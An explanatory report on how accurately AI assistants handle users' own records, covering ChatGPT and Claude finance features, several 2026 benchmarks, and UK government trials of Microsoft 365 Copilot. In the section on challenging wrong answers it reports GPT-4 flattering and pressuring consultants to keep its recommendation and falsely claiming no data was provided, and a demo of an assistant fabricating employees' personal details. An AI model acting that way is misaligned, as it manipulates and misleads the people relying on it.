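OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to evaluate the feature on difficult personal finance tasks. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model for Finances at launch, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now wants access to your bank account* adds that an older model, GPT-5.3 Instant, scored 59.4.

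GPT-5.5 Thinking's score of 79 is a weighted composite of accuracy and expert-graded response quality, so it does not mean that the model got 21% of answers wrong. If the two parts had equal weight, a model could score 79 with 98 for quality and 60 for accuracy, or with 68 for quality and 90 for accuracy. The first model's advice would be rated highly even though its figures were unreliable. OpenAI's announcement does not include the weights or separate scores for quality and accuracy.

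Even a separate accuracy score might not distinguish misread records from other errors, such as misstating a tax rule or miscalculating a loan. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether the test data included missing accounts, old balances or pending duplicates. Academic tests on bank statements come closer to measuring how often a model misreads records.

The benchmark suggests that newer models handle financial questions much better than GPT-5.3 Instant. But the scores date from May, and OpenAI's help page does not name the current model. OpenAI also does not appear to have published a newer score for Finances, so the figures may describe a model that most users no longer get.

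### A savings plan that does not add up

The launch announcement also contains a sample answer whose arithmetic is easy to check. A user on a $110,000 salary asks for help saving a little more. ChatGPT lists spending by category from 1 February to 9 May, proposes monthly caps and forecasts how much each cap will save. Those dates cover 98 days, or about 3.2 months, and dividing the spending in each category by 3.2 gives the monthly averages below.

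| Category | Spending over 98 days | Monthly average | Proposed cap | Saving at that cap | ChatGPT's forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dining | $1,620 | $503 | $450 | $53 | $150–$250 |
| Shopping | $1,250 | $388 | $300 | $88 | $150–$250 |
| Transport | $1,450 | $450 | $400 | $50 | $100–$200 |

ChatGPT's final sum includes $550 a month in savings from these three caps, but based on its own spending figures, they would save about $190. Even if none of the spending had fallen in May, which would make the averages higher, the saving would be only $290.

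The plan adds forecasts for groceries and subscriptions to reach a total of about $705 a month, a figure The Decoder repeated in its report on the launch. ChatGPT then recommends automatically transferring $500 a month to savings. Even if the forecasts are right, the caps would free up only about $345 a month, so anyone without other money to spare would be about $155 short each month.

This is one example, probably chosen for its clarity, and it cannot show how often such errors occur. ChatGPT makes the error when it turns past spending into a forecast. The category totals it starts from may be accurate, so a user who checked them against the bank's records might find no mistake.

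### An independent trial and the available remedies

Detailed hands-on reviews are scarce. The main one, TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT's new finance feature*, is favourable. The reviewer, Eric Hal Schwartz, asked how much he had spent eating out that year and received a breakdown by restaurant. ChatGPT noted a recent increase, which he attributed to warmer weather, and some spikes that he recognised as birthdays and family celebrations. He does not mention comparing the total with his statements. Recognising the pattern is some evidence that ChatGPT had the right transactions, but the same spikes would appear if it had missed a few meals or counted some twice.

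He found the list of subscriptions especially practical because it gathered charges he would otherwise have had to find himself. ChatGPT told him the charges appeared "consistently each month". A method that relies on monthly repetition would miss annual subscriptions, which are among the easiest to forget. A year of bank history might contain only one payment for each.

ChatGPT handled another question well. When Schwartz asked what had changed in his spending that month, it picked out several large purchases at unfamiliar places and offered more detail. He explained that they were gifts, which bank data would not have shown, and it treated them as a one-off increase.

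If a total looks wrong, OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT which transactions it included. In the invented month, the list should quickly reveal the $600 card payment and the $400 transfer. It would not include a purchase on an unconnected card, so the user also needs to check which accounts and dates the answer covers. ChatGPT may cite its source data without being asked, but OpenAI does not promise that it always will.

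The user can then ask ChatGPT to reclassify a transaction and remember the correction. This works best for regular transactions, such as a monthly transfer to the same savings account. It is less safe for a merchant that sells many kinds of things. If a user says "That Amazon payment was a gift," an assistant that applied the correction to every Amazon payment would create a new error. The correction also has to reach the model in later conversations, and Google lists overlooked corrections among the known problems with its own assistant.

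All these remedies depend on the user suspecting a mistake. According to Plaid figures cited in *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts* (Ehsan, 2026), almost two in three Americans who have used Plaid to connect a bank to an AI assistant were new to finance apps that run on it. Some may have used other budgeting tools, but many probably have no second spending total to compare with ChatGPT's.

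### Claude Personal Finance

Anthropic released a similar feature for its assistant, Claude, on 5 November 2026. In *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026), the company promised "straight answers from the accounts you connect". A test version is available to US subscribers on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans. Like ChatGPT, Claude reads accounts through Plaid and cannot move money. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* that Claude can flag duplicate charges and rising subscription costs, and that Anthropic advises users to verify important figures.

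Claude receives up to 24 months of transactions, along with balances and credit limits. According to Ehsan, it does not have access to investment holdings, trades, interest rates or loan terms, and Anthropic warns that balances may lag. If a user asks which of two loans to pay off first, Claude has both balances, but the answer usually depends on the interest rates, so it should ask for them before answering. ChatGPT may have the rates if the lenders share them.

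ChatGPT and Claude also treat corrections differently. Era's *How to use Claude Personal Finance with any bank* reports that Anthropic designed Claude not to save anything to memory from a chat in which it has used a person's accounts, or to search that chat later. Era sells a competing service that keeps such memories, so it has a reason to stress the limitation. A Claude user may have to explain the same savings transfer in every new chat, but a mistaken correction in one chat should not distort the totals in the next.

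## Tests on bank statements and financial questions

OpenAI's composite score for its finance feature does not show which mistakes the model made, but several research tests from 2026 give more detail. A model may choose the wrong transactions, add up the right ones incorrectly, or correctly calculate a figure the user did not ask for.

When an assistant reports the wrong quantity, the error is especially hard to notice because the figure itself is real. Suppose a user earned $3,000 last month, spent $2,010 and moved $400 into a savings account. "How much did I save last month?" could mean the $400 or the $990 left after spending, and the answer would look right even if the assistant gave the figure the user didn't mean.

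### One question with five correct answers

Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, studied this error using Indian mutual funds. Each fund comes in two plans, Direct and Regular, which hold the same investments but charge different fees. Investors can pay in a lump sum or a fixed amount every month. One of the paper's questions, "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?", has at least five correct answers for periods ending on 30 September 2026.

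| Plan and way of investing | Period | Return per year |
|---|---|---:|
| Regular, gains kept in the fund | 3 years | 13.97% |
| Direct, gains kept in the fund | 3 years | 14.72% |
| Regular, with regular payouts to the investor | 3 years | 15.12% |
| Direct, 5,000 rupees invested every month | 5 years | 13.66% |
| Direct, one lump sum | 5 years | 15.67% |

On an investment of 1 million rupees, the first two figures differ by about 29,300 rupees over the three years. Yadav and colleagues use the term "frame collapse" for when an assistant bases its answer on one interpretation without establishing that it is the right one or telling the user that it has chosen one.

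### When the data contains one unclear figure

Their first study used 22 questions, each in three wordings. One wording was precise and left only one possible answer. The other two were vague about something, such as which plan the user meant. Each question came with no data, thin data or labelled data. Thin data was a single record whose field name did not make clear what its figure measured. Labelled data included every candidate figure with a full description. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B answered every combination, giving 594 answers.

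One question was about the net inflow into equity funds, which is the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The thin record had the category "Equity" and a field called "growth" with the value 84955. GPT-4.1 reported a net inflow of 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million). But that value was the month's change in the funds' total assets, which also includes market movements. GPT-4.1's answer was nearly three times the true net inflow of 29,329 crore.

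Yadav and colleagues excluded four questions whose thin records had incorrect labels, which left 162 thin-data answers. The models got 96 of these wrong and asked the user a question in only one. All 96 errors were among the 126 answers where the record held a different quantity from the one requested. When the models had labelled data for the same questions, they got 7 of 126 wrong.

The error rate was 83% for vague questions and 62% for precise ones, so careful phrasing offers limited protection when the data is unclear. Vague questions produced 70 of the 96 errors, partly because there were twice as many vague questions as precise ones. Their error rate may be somewhat high because the grading rules counted an answer as wrong if it correctly described its figure but did not mention the alternative. An AI model graded the answers, and a person with financial training who regraded 50 of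 them largely agreed with it.

Some of these errors would change an investor's conclusion. In all nine thin-data answers to one question, the models wrongly reported that a category of funds had beaten the Nifty 50, an index of large Indian companies. The funds had returned 8.2%, while the index had returned 8.9% with dividends included, as India's regulator requires for such comparisons. The record gave 7.6% for the index, a figure that left out dividends.

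Because the three models were fairly old, Yadav and colleagues repeated the thin-data test on five others. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better, getting 38 of 126 answers wrong, and it usually pointed out the problem or asked a question. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 99 wrong, and three small open-weight models each got between 106 and 113 wrong. These rates do not show how often the error happens in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately supplied the wrong figure.

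Clearer field names prevented only some of the errors. A further test on the three small models kept the wrong figure but renamed its field to describe it accurately. When the figure belonged to a different company or plan, for example, the number of mislabelled answers fell from 42 to 10 out of 54. When it measured something close to the requested quantity, such as the change in assets instead of the net inflow, the number fell only from 59 to 57 out of 72. If a bank renamed a field from "balance" to "available balance", models might therefore still report it as the current balance.

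### Choosing an interpretation without saying so

In the second study, eleven current models answered 148 questions about ten real funds, once from a table and once with look-up tools, giving 3,256 answers. Some questions did not specify the plan, and others did not specify whether the investor had paid in once or every month. The study gave the models clearly labelled data for each interpretation.

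Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the answers and recorded which interpretation each answer used. They agreed on 713 answers that gave a figure for an open question. In 149 of these (21%), the model being tested had chosen an interpretation without saying so. Five models produced 140 of the 149: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7, Qwen3.5-122B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol named the open choice in all of their own answers that they agreed about. They disagreed about some of the answers they had produced with tools. If all of these disputed answers had failed to name the choice, the failure rates would be 10% for Claude and 30% for GPT.

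Of the 149 silent answers, 81 assumed a single lump sum, although the user had written "I have been investing... since 2021". In the HDFC example, that assumption raises the five-year return from 13.66% to 15.67% a year. The models could generally do the calculations, since most of them answered between 75% and 99% of questions correctly when the question specified everything.

Even when models gave both plans' returns, they put the plan from the first column first in 130 of 145 answers. Swapping the columns changed which plan came first in 61 of 84 pairs of answers. Showing both figures is still much better than leaving one out, and the researchers did not test whether readers rely on the first figure they see.

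Yadav and colleagues also used GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the thin-data answers from the first study, without telling it what the user had meant. It identified 23 of the 44 mislabelled figures when given the data, and 40 when also given a description of what each field measured. Even with that description, it passed 42 of the 52 answers in which the assistant had interpreted a vague question differently from the user without saying so.

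### Four months of bank statements

In *CL-bench Life*, Dou, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a user's complete bank statements for four months. The user had lost income after an injury and was planning to move. She asked for her largest "financial leak", meaning the recurring spending that most held back her savings. She also asked for three to five transactions as evidence, a total for each month and for the whole period, and a comparison with her savings goal for March.

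GPT-5.4 correctly identified convenience stores as the user's spending leak, despite distractions such as gambling and subscription charges, and found the savings goal. But every monthly total was wrong, partly because it counted cash withdrawn from ATMs at convenience stores as money spent there. The user could have spent that cash on anything.

The withdrawals do not fully explain the wrong totals. Dou and colleagues anticipated that a model might include them, so they also calculated the correct totals with withdrawals included. GPT-5.4's figures didn't match those either, so it must also have missed transactions, wrongly included others or added incorrectly. The user would learn which habit to cut, but not how much money that would save.

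This was one of 405 tasks in the benchmark. People built the tasks from everyday material such as group chats, notes, workout logs and transaction records. Each task includes all the information needed to answer it, so the model doesn't have to retrieve anything. The annotators wrote 5,348 yes-or-no criteria, about 13 per task, and GPT-5.1 judged the answers against them. A model solves a task only if its answer meets every criterion.

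GPT-5.4 had the best score of the ten models tested, 19.3%, and the average was 13.8%. GPT-5.4 also scored 19.3% on the group of tasks that includes transaction records. These scores are low partly because the scoring is strict. When meeting 60% of the criteria was enough, GPT-5.4 solved about 77% of tasks. That looser standard is reasonable for a summary of a group chat, but someone who asks for a total needs the right number.

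Later results show no clear improvement. In October, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran all 405 tasks on Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, GLM-5 and GPT-6-Luna for *Ask Before You Answer*. The models solved 14.6% of tasks on average when they answered directly. The researchers tested no models from Anthropic or Google, so the best current score may be higher.

### Picking transactions for a mortgage application

Mortgage lenders compare a borrower's bank statements with the loan application. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on this work. An agent received 60 days of transactions (about 34 on average) and an application form listing the borrower's job, assets and debts, then answered one question about them. The researchers adapted 47 questions from ones users had asked a working loan assistant, and created four cases for each. The statements were artificial, with patterns modelled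 on 300 real ones.

Only one of the 47 questions asks for an amount of money. The others ask for a yes or no, a list of accounts, or a list of transactions, such as the deposits that count as large. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model chooses the right transactions, and arithmetic mistakes are unlikely to affect the score. It scores answers with F1, which penalises both extra and missing items. A perfect list scores 100.

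Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 80.8, but scored only 72.2 on transaction lists. It included at least one wrong transaction in its answers to 36.7% of those questions and never left out a correct one. An assistant that did this when totalling a user's spending would overstate the total.

Toles and colleagues read the reasoning behind 36 of Gemini's wrong lists. In a third of them, Gemini had misclassified a transaction from its description, for instance by treating a personal loan as a "buy now, pay later" purchase. In 28%, it had not compared amounts properly and had accepted rent payments that exceeded the total on the application. Another 22% came from a lack of specialist knowledge, such as wrongly assuming that every wire transfer is international.

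In their remedy, CRIT, the model lists every transaction that might be relevant and states what it has to assume to include each one. It then rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5, where 5 means it needed no assumptions. A program removes every transaction rated below 5. The table shows the effect on four of the seven models. The last two columns give the share of transaction-list questions with at least one extra or missing item.

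| Model | Overall F1 | Extra transactions | Missing transactions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8 → 83.6 | 36.7% → 29.3% | 0.0% → 3.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.9 → 80.4 | 34.7% → 31.0% | 1.3% → 7.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7 → 77.8 | 25.7% → 29.7% | 0.7% → 5.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64.0 → 72.6 | 42.3% → 26.7% | 5.7% → 5.3% |

CRIT improved six of the seven models, mostly the weaker ones. GPT-5.5's gain was small enough to be due to chance, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got worse. The researchers chose the cut-off of 5 by trying different values on Gemini, which may slightly inflate Gemini's result. A lender more worried about missing a debt than about checking a false one could lower the cut-off, or have a loan officer review transactions rated 3 or 4.

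Running the same model again would probably not expose many of these errors. The benchmark has two sets of documents for each question and answer. When Gemini got the first set wrong, it also got the second wrong 76% of the time, compared with 7% when it got the first right. This suggests a consistent misunderstanding rather than random slips.

One such misunderstanding involved people's names. Toles and colleagues added deposits that differed only in the sender's name and asked which could be of foreign origin. Gemini never picked deposits from people with English names but always picked deposits from people whose names were in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. A name does not show where money came from, so the model was treating a guess as a fact about the borrower's account. Across the seven models, CRIT reduced the gap between English and non-English names from 58 to 33 percentage points.

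### What code can fix

A model can write a short program to do a calculation instead of working it out in text. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps on questions about fees, interest and payments under real credit card agreements. Accuracy rose for all 11 models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5, for example, improved from 76.7% to 79.0%.

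The gains were modest because arithmetic was rarely the main problem. Hiray and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from GPT-OSS-120B and found calculation errors in only 14%. The model used the wrong formula or contract rule in 70% and missed a condition, such as a minimum fee, in 54%. Some answers had more than one error. If a model applies the interest rate for purchases to a cash advance, the charge will be wrong even if a program does the arithmetic correctly.

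A program would also have added up the convenience-store transactions correctly, but the model would still have had to leave out the ATM withdrawals. Similarly, ChatGPT must leave out card payments and transfers when it totals spending.

Qi and colleagues tested a method on CL-bench Life that addresses both choosing the right items and adding them up. Before answering, the model lists what the request requires and what it must find, such as every transaction that fits the user's description. After drafting an answer, it gathers supporting evidence, and code checks that the quotes are genuine, that counts match the items listed and that the inputs add up to the total. The average share of tasks solved rose from 14.6% to 21.0%. With GPT-6-Luna, 89% of the gain in criteria met came from the steps before the check, which mainly improved numerical details.

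### What a clarifying question can fix

A user who asks about saving could mean the $400 transfer or the $990 left over, and no program can determine which. Questions about company accounts can be ambiguous in the same way. In 2023, Meta's operating income was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for the division that includes Facebook and Instagram. For *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) wrote 173 such questions, each with two defensible answers, and tested whether models could find out which answer the user wanted.

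When given the intended meaning, five models answered 90% to 95% of the questions correctly. When the models had to discover it by asking yes-or-no questions, the best of those five scored 28.9%. In a smaller trial that included newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 reached 44%. GPT-5 asked a clarifying question in almost every case, usually about the right ambiguity, but gave the intended answer only 20.2% of the time. Forcing it to ask four rounds of questions reduced that to 1.5%.

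These results probably understate how useful asking a question would be in an ordinary chat. The simulated user could reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and people who took part of the same test scored just 30%. A real user could answer "the whole company". But models may not ask at all. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed essential information from finance exam questions and found that general-purpose models tended to guess.

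Asking for clarification too often also makes an assistant less useful. Yadav and colleagues instructed gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, to compare what the question asked for with what each field measured before answering. With thin data, its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but its clarifying questions rose from 1 to 33, and it no longer gave any of the 11 plainly correct answers it had given before. It also produced 21 unnecessary clarifying questions about labelled data.

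An assistant with access to the user's records can sometimes look up a fact instead of asking the user for it. In a third study, Yadav and colleagues asked models how much an investor would receive, or owe in tax, after selling a fund. The answer depended on a fact in the investor's records, such as whether they lived in India. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the fact in 1 of 10 runs when a tool's description mentioned it, and in all 10 when the system required the lookup. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked it up without being told to and answered correctly in all 20 of their runs.

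When the records do not make clear what the user meant, the assistant can give both figures: "You moved $400 into savings and had $990 left after spending." Yadav and colleagues recommend labelling every figure with the interpretation behind it, although they did not test this. The assistant does need to ask about the cash from the convenience-store ATMs, because the statements cannot show how the user spent it.

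## Microsoft 365 Copilot in a UK government department

People at work often ask an assistant about documents that colleagues wrote or meetings they missed, so they are less likely to spot a mistake than someone asking about their own spending. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers such questions inside Outlook, Teams, Word and Excel. Twelve UK government organisations gave it to 20,000 staff in late 2024. The most detailed account of Copilot's errors comes from one of them, the Department for Business and Trade.

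### What Copilot can read

Copilot reaches an organisation's data through Microsoft Graph, a service that connects its emails, chats, documents, calendars and meetings. The meeting data includes transcripts, according to Sanfilippo in *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Architecture*. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* also lists the web and any files the user attaches as sources.

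A transcript can be wrong before Copilot reads it. If the speech recognition software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", a summary that gives the figure as 50 matches the transcript but not what was said in the meeting. Someone could catch the error only by checking a recording or remembering the meeting.

Microsoft says Copilot reads only what the user has permission to open. Two colleagues can therefore get different answers to the same question, and each may be unaware of files that only the other can open. Permissions can also be too broad. The Government Digital Service, in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), warned that Copilot's searches may bring up files that users should not have been able to open. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails when Copilot launched "staggering". Besides the privacy problem, broad access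 adds more abandoned drafts and old copies that Copilot could retrieve instead of the right document.

### How many workers noticed false information

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers a pilot that the Department for Business and Trade ran from October to December 2024. The department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. In November it asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, recording each task they used Copilot for. It analysed 300 diaries (a 32% response rate), 82% of them written by volunteers. The evaluators also interviewed 13 users, consulted six colleagues who did not have Copilot, and watched 11 people carry out set tasks.

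The diary included a question on whether users had at any time "encountered any false or misleading information presented as fact". Of the 300 respondents, 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% were unsure. Another 22% did not answer, and 3% had not used Copilot. Among those who answered yes or no, about a third reported encountering false or misleading information.

The 22% is a share of people, so it does not show how many of Copilot's answers were wrong. Someone who saw one false statement in three months counts the same as someone who saw one every day. Microsoft's dashboard recorded an average of 72 Copilot actions per user over the whole pilot, which suggests about 40 by the time of the diaries. If every user had taken 40 actions and false statements had occurred at random, a rate of about one in 160 actions would have led 22% of users to see at least one. The rate could have been much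 higher if a few users had seen most of the false statements.

Users could also report only the errors they noticed. A worker who relied on a wrong summary and never opened the original would have answered "no".

The question was also not limited to users' records, so a wrong answer about history would count. The department did not publish a breakdown of what the false information concerned. Only about 31% of the 1,424 tasks in the diaries were meeting summaries, summaries of emails and other messages, or searches for existing information, which are the uses closest to asking about one's own records. Most of the others involved writing, editing, brainstorming or general questions. On the other hand, users might not call a meeting summary "false" if it left out an important decision, although it would misrepresent the meeting.

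### The observed tasks

To check the diaries, the evaluators gave invented work tasks to six people with Copilot and five without. Three people from each group analysed a spreadsheet and presented the results on a slide. The other three Copilot users and two non-users wrote a summary comparing two reports, then a short email about it. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot marked the work from 1 to 5.

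| Task | Accuracy, with Copilot | Accuracy, without | Time, with Copilot | Time, without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Excel analysis | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 |
| PowerPoint slide | 1.5 | 5.0 | 10:47 | 18:30 |
| Summary of two reports | 4.0 | 2.5 | 12:37 | 41:34 |
| Email | 4.3 | 4.0 | 07:30 | 07:43 |

One person's score can change these averages a lot. If one of the two non-users had scored two points higher on the summary, the non-users' average would have risen from 2.5 to 3.5. The Copilot users' average of 1.5 for the spreadsheet can't come from three whole-number marks, so the analyst either gave half marks or scored fewer than three of their spreadsheets. The department says to treat the results with caution because the participants may have differed in skill.

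The pattern fits Roig's finding that models were much better at extracting information than at combining it. The summary required Copilot to read two documents the user had supplied, while the spreadsheet required calculations across many rows. But the scores are for work a person produced with Copilot's help, so they cannot show whether Copilot or the user made the mistakes.

Spreadsheet users reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time. The average saving was 0.6 hours per task after the department adjusted for unused outputs and extra work. In observed spreadsheet tasks, however, Copilot users took about four and a half minutes longer than their colleagues. The department concluded that bias had little effect on its time-saving results, but it acknowledged that the observed times for both Excel and PowerPoint conflicted with the diaries. If people misjudge how long a task took,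 they may also misjudge how accurate the result is.

Meeting summaries were the most common use of Copilot, with 234 diary entries, but the evaluators did not independently measure their accuracy because they could not fit the task into this kind of session.

### What users said about checking

Interviewees generally trusted Copilot with basic tasks and said they regularly checked its output before using it. One advised colleagues "always to double check". Others did not check everything, and some admitted to reviewing output less thoroughly if they were not going to share it. Lighter review makes sense for a rough list of ideas but is riskier for a summary of a long email thread. A user who wrongly concludes from the summary that no reply is needed may never show it to anyone who could correct the mistake.

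In 48% of the diary entries about meetings and 51% of those about writing emails, users said they spent less time on quality assurance than they would have without Copilot. They may have found little to correct, or they may have looked less carefully, and the diaries don't show which. Data analysis and slides were the weakest areas in the observed tasks. In 15% of the entries about data analysis, users said either that they had not checked the output or that the comparison did not apply.

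The larger trials also relied on what users reported. The Government Digital Service surveyed participants across all twelve organisations, including the Department for Business and Trade, and received 7,115 responses. Users estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% would not have wanted to return to working without it. Some raised concerns about incorrect information, but the report gives no figure comparable to the department's 22%. According to the report, Copilot agents (tailored versions of the assistant) also had difficulty identifying which documents in a folder they had used.

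Estimates of time saved can hide errors, because a worker who accepts a wrong summary in two minutes saves more time than one who spends ten minutes correcting it. Some staff at the Department for Work and Pensions, which also took part, found that checking took so long they might have been better off doing the work by hand.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) surveyed 1,716 of its 3,549 Copilot users in February 2025. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) reports that 85% rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good. A comparison with 2,535 non-users estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. The comparison also covered job satisfaction and perceived quality of work, but not the accuracy of meeting notes, so the 85% figure reflects only users' opinions.

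Still, many of these users had attended the meetings and could recognise a bad summary. Interviewees said their confidence often came from already knowing the material. They also used Copilot to catch up after an absence, when they lacked that knowledge. Some were frustrated that Copilot's searches sometimes returned irrelevant documents that only shared a keyword with the question.

### How errors spread at work

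Suppose Priya asks in a meeting whether the team should cancel a contract, and everyone agrees to keep it. The summary "Priya proposed cancelling the contract" would misreport her question as a proposal. Colleagues who missed the meeting might hold that against her, and she may never see the summary.

AI tools have attributed invented words to real people. Bard made up an email from Kevin Roose when asked to search his inbox. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that Benj Edwards, a journalist, lost his job in 2026 for publishing quotes that AI had made up. It also cites a book about AI and truth in which The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotes. Those last two cases come from publishing, so the same error is a risk in meeting notes but has not been documented there. Disagreement may increase the risk, since policy staff told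 the Government Digital Service that Copilot struggled when its sources contained contrasting opinions.

Omissions in workplace notes are better documented. In a Yale study described by Axios, AI-drafted clinical notes often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. A doctor reading such a note later might assume that nobody had asked the patient about the missing detail.

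An assistant can also treat an old file as current policy. In a hypothetical example, a department raises its hotel limit from £100 to £130 a night but keeps the new policy in a folder that some staff cannot open. If the old policy is still on a shared drive, Copilot could tell those staff that the limit is £100 and link to a genuine official document. Untidy filing alone could cause this error. The Government Digital Service urged organisations to keep their information management up to date. Showing the policy's date beside the answer would help, although an old date does not prove that a newer version exists.

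The error about Priya becomes harder to correct if someone copies the summary into the official minutes. When a manager asks Copilot six months later who wanted to cancel the contract, it finds the minutes and names her. This answer matches the minutes and links to them, so checking it against its source won't reveal the error. If the organisation has deleted the transcript, the minutes may be the only record left.

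This risk also has no documented case, but organisations are about to store many more machine-written accounts of meetings. Redmond (2026) reports in *AI-generated Meeting Archive Files for Teams Meetings* that users with Copilot licences will soon see AI-generated archive files for their Teams meetings. If Copilot searches these files alongside transcripts and human-written minutes, it should at least show users which kind of record an answer came from.

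Readers cannot easily tell when Copilot has been used. In an Australian government trial in 2024, 61% of managers surveyed could not confidently identify Copilot's output, according to the Australian Government's *Evaluation findings*. The Department for Business and Trade had a disclaimer for staff to add to work they had done with AI. None of the staff interviewed mentioned having to use the disclaimer, though some participants in the observed tasks did add it.

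False information about colleagues could cause trouble even if nobody writes it down. Knostic's *LLMs can fabricate sensitive personal information* describes a demonstration in an artificial company, where a workplace assistant searched an HR folder for an employee's personal details, did not find them, and made them up. If an assistant did the same with salaries, an employee might confront a manager over a pay gap that did not exist. Knostic, which sells a product that blocks such answers, gives no failure rate. Larger tests on simulated companies measure these errors more systematically.

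### Challenging a wrong answer

Workers who suspect a mistake often start by asking the assistant whether it is sure. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of how GPT-4 responded when 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned it. The consultants had to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies.

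When a consultant first pushed back, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and attempts at rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". In one reply, GPT-4 gave a consultant the excuse that "it seems you did not provide any financial data". A user can check that kind of claim by rereading the chat.

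The size of the study is unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, possibly counting people who never challenged the model. Downes, a critic of the study, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. The second objection limits what the study can show about users' records. It may be reasonable for a model to defend its choice of clothing brand, since experts could disagree. It would be much worse to defend a wrong account of an email, because the account can be checked against the email.

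Other assistants readily back down when questioned. In Knostic's demonstration, the assistant retracted the invented details when asked whether they were true. Axios notes that chatbots often admit a mistake and then make another. Whether a model stands by its answer is therefore poor evidence of what the records contain. Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat, which for a question about work records means opening the email, policy or transcript. Companies could also have a second model criticise the first one's answers, but it would approve the claim about Priya if it saw only the minutes.

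Some workers will not challenge the assistant at all. According to a March 2026 paper cited by Axios, service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. An organisation that wants accurate minutes could ask someone who attended each meeting to approve them, and compare a few sets of minutes with the recordings.

### Changes since the pilot

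The Department for Work and Pensions published its evaluation in January 2026, but the trial ended in March 2025, so the evaluation describes much the same product as the earlier reports. Copilot has changed a good deal since then. Its work features now run on GPT-5.6, according to *What is Copilot?* (Vivek, 2025, updated July 2026). In *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Spataro (2026) announced further additions in November, including Home, Autopilot, Workspaces and Code.

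Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026) reports that Copilot now learns about users from their Teams chats, meeting transcripts and emails, and that users and administrators can only turn the whole setting on or off. What it learns could help Copilot work out which project a vague question refers to. But if it wrongly concludes from a few emails that someone manages a project, later answers could repeat the mistake, and turning off the setting would also remove the useful information.

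A newer model would probably do better on the department's spreadsheet task than Copilot did in early 2025, but it would still give the old hotel limit to a worker who had access only to the old policy.

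## Finding one record and totalling many in the EnronQA and Era tests

Copilot's users could report only the mistakes they noticed. Researchers can also count the mistakes that users miss if they use a test with known right answers, but building one requires private records that they are free to publish. For email, they often use messages from Enron, an American energy company whose staff inboxes a federal regulator released in 2003 while investigating energy markets. *EnronQA* (Ryan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 528,304 questions about 103,638 of those emails, from 150 inboxes. Recent models do well on it but much worse on tests that ask for a total or a ranking, because those answers depend on many records at once.

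### How EnronQA writes its questions

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read each email and wrote questions about it. A question entered the test only if it passed four checks.

Each question had to be specific enough for the model to pick out the email that answered it from ten similar ones. "What time is the meeting?" would probably fail, since many emails mention a meeting. The question also had to be objective, so two models from different developers had to give the same answer after reading the email. Llama's version of that answer became the ground truth. The same two models then tried to answer without the email, and if either succeeded, the question was too easy to guess. Finally, Llama rated the question's quality using a set of rules that had matched human ratings on 17 of 20 questions. When a question failed a check, the model rewrote it and tried again.

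The third check matters because models have memorised much of the public web. Many popular tests draw their questions from Wikipedia, and a model can score above 60% on some of them without any documents. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Llama scored higher without search than with any search that ranked the right article first less than 85% of the time. A higher score on such a test may therefore come from better memory rather than better search. On EnronQA, models score below 5% without the emails.

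Part of that difference comes from the check. Llama 3.1 70B helped to remove the questions it could answer unaided and was then tested on the rest, so it was bound to score badly. But Koshorek and colleagues found a similar contrast without such a filter. Given no documents, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 71% of their questions about football World Cups, which Wikipedia covers, and 5% of those about invented hotels.

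### How often the right email turns up

Recall at k is the share of questions for which the needed record is among the top k search results. Suppose a test has four questions. The search ranks the right email first for one question, third for another and eighth for another, and doesn't find it for the last. Recall at 1 is 25%, recall at 5 is 50%, and recall at 10 is 75%.

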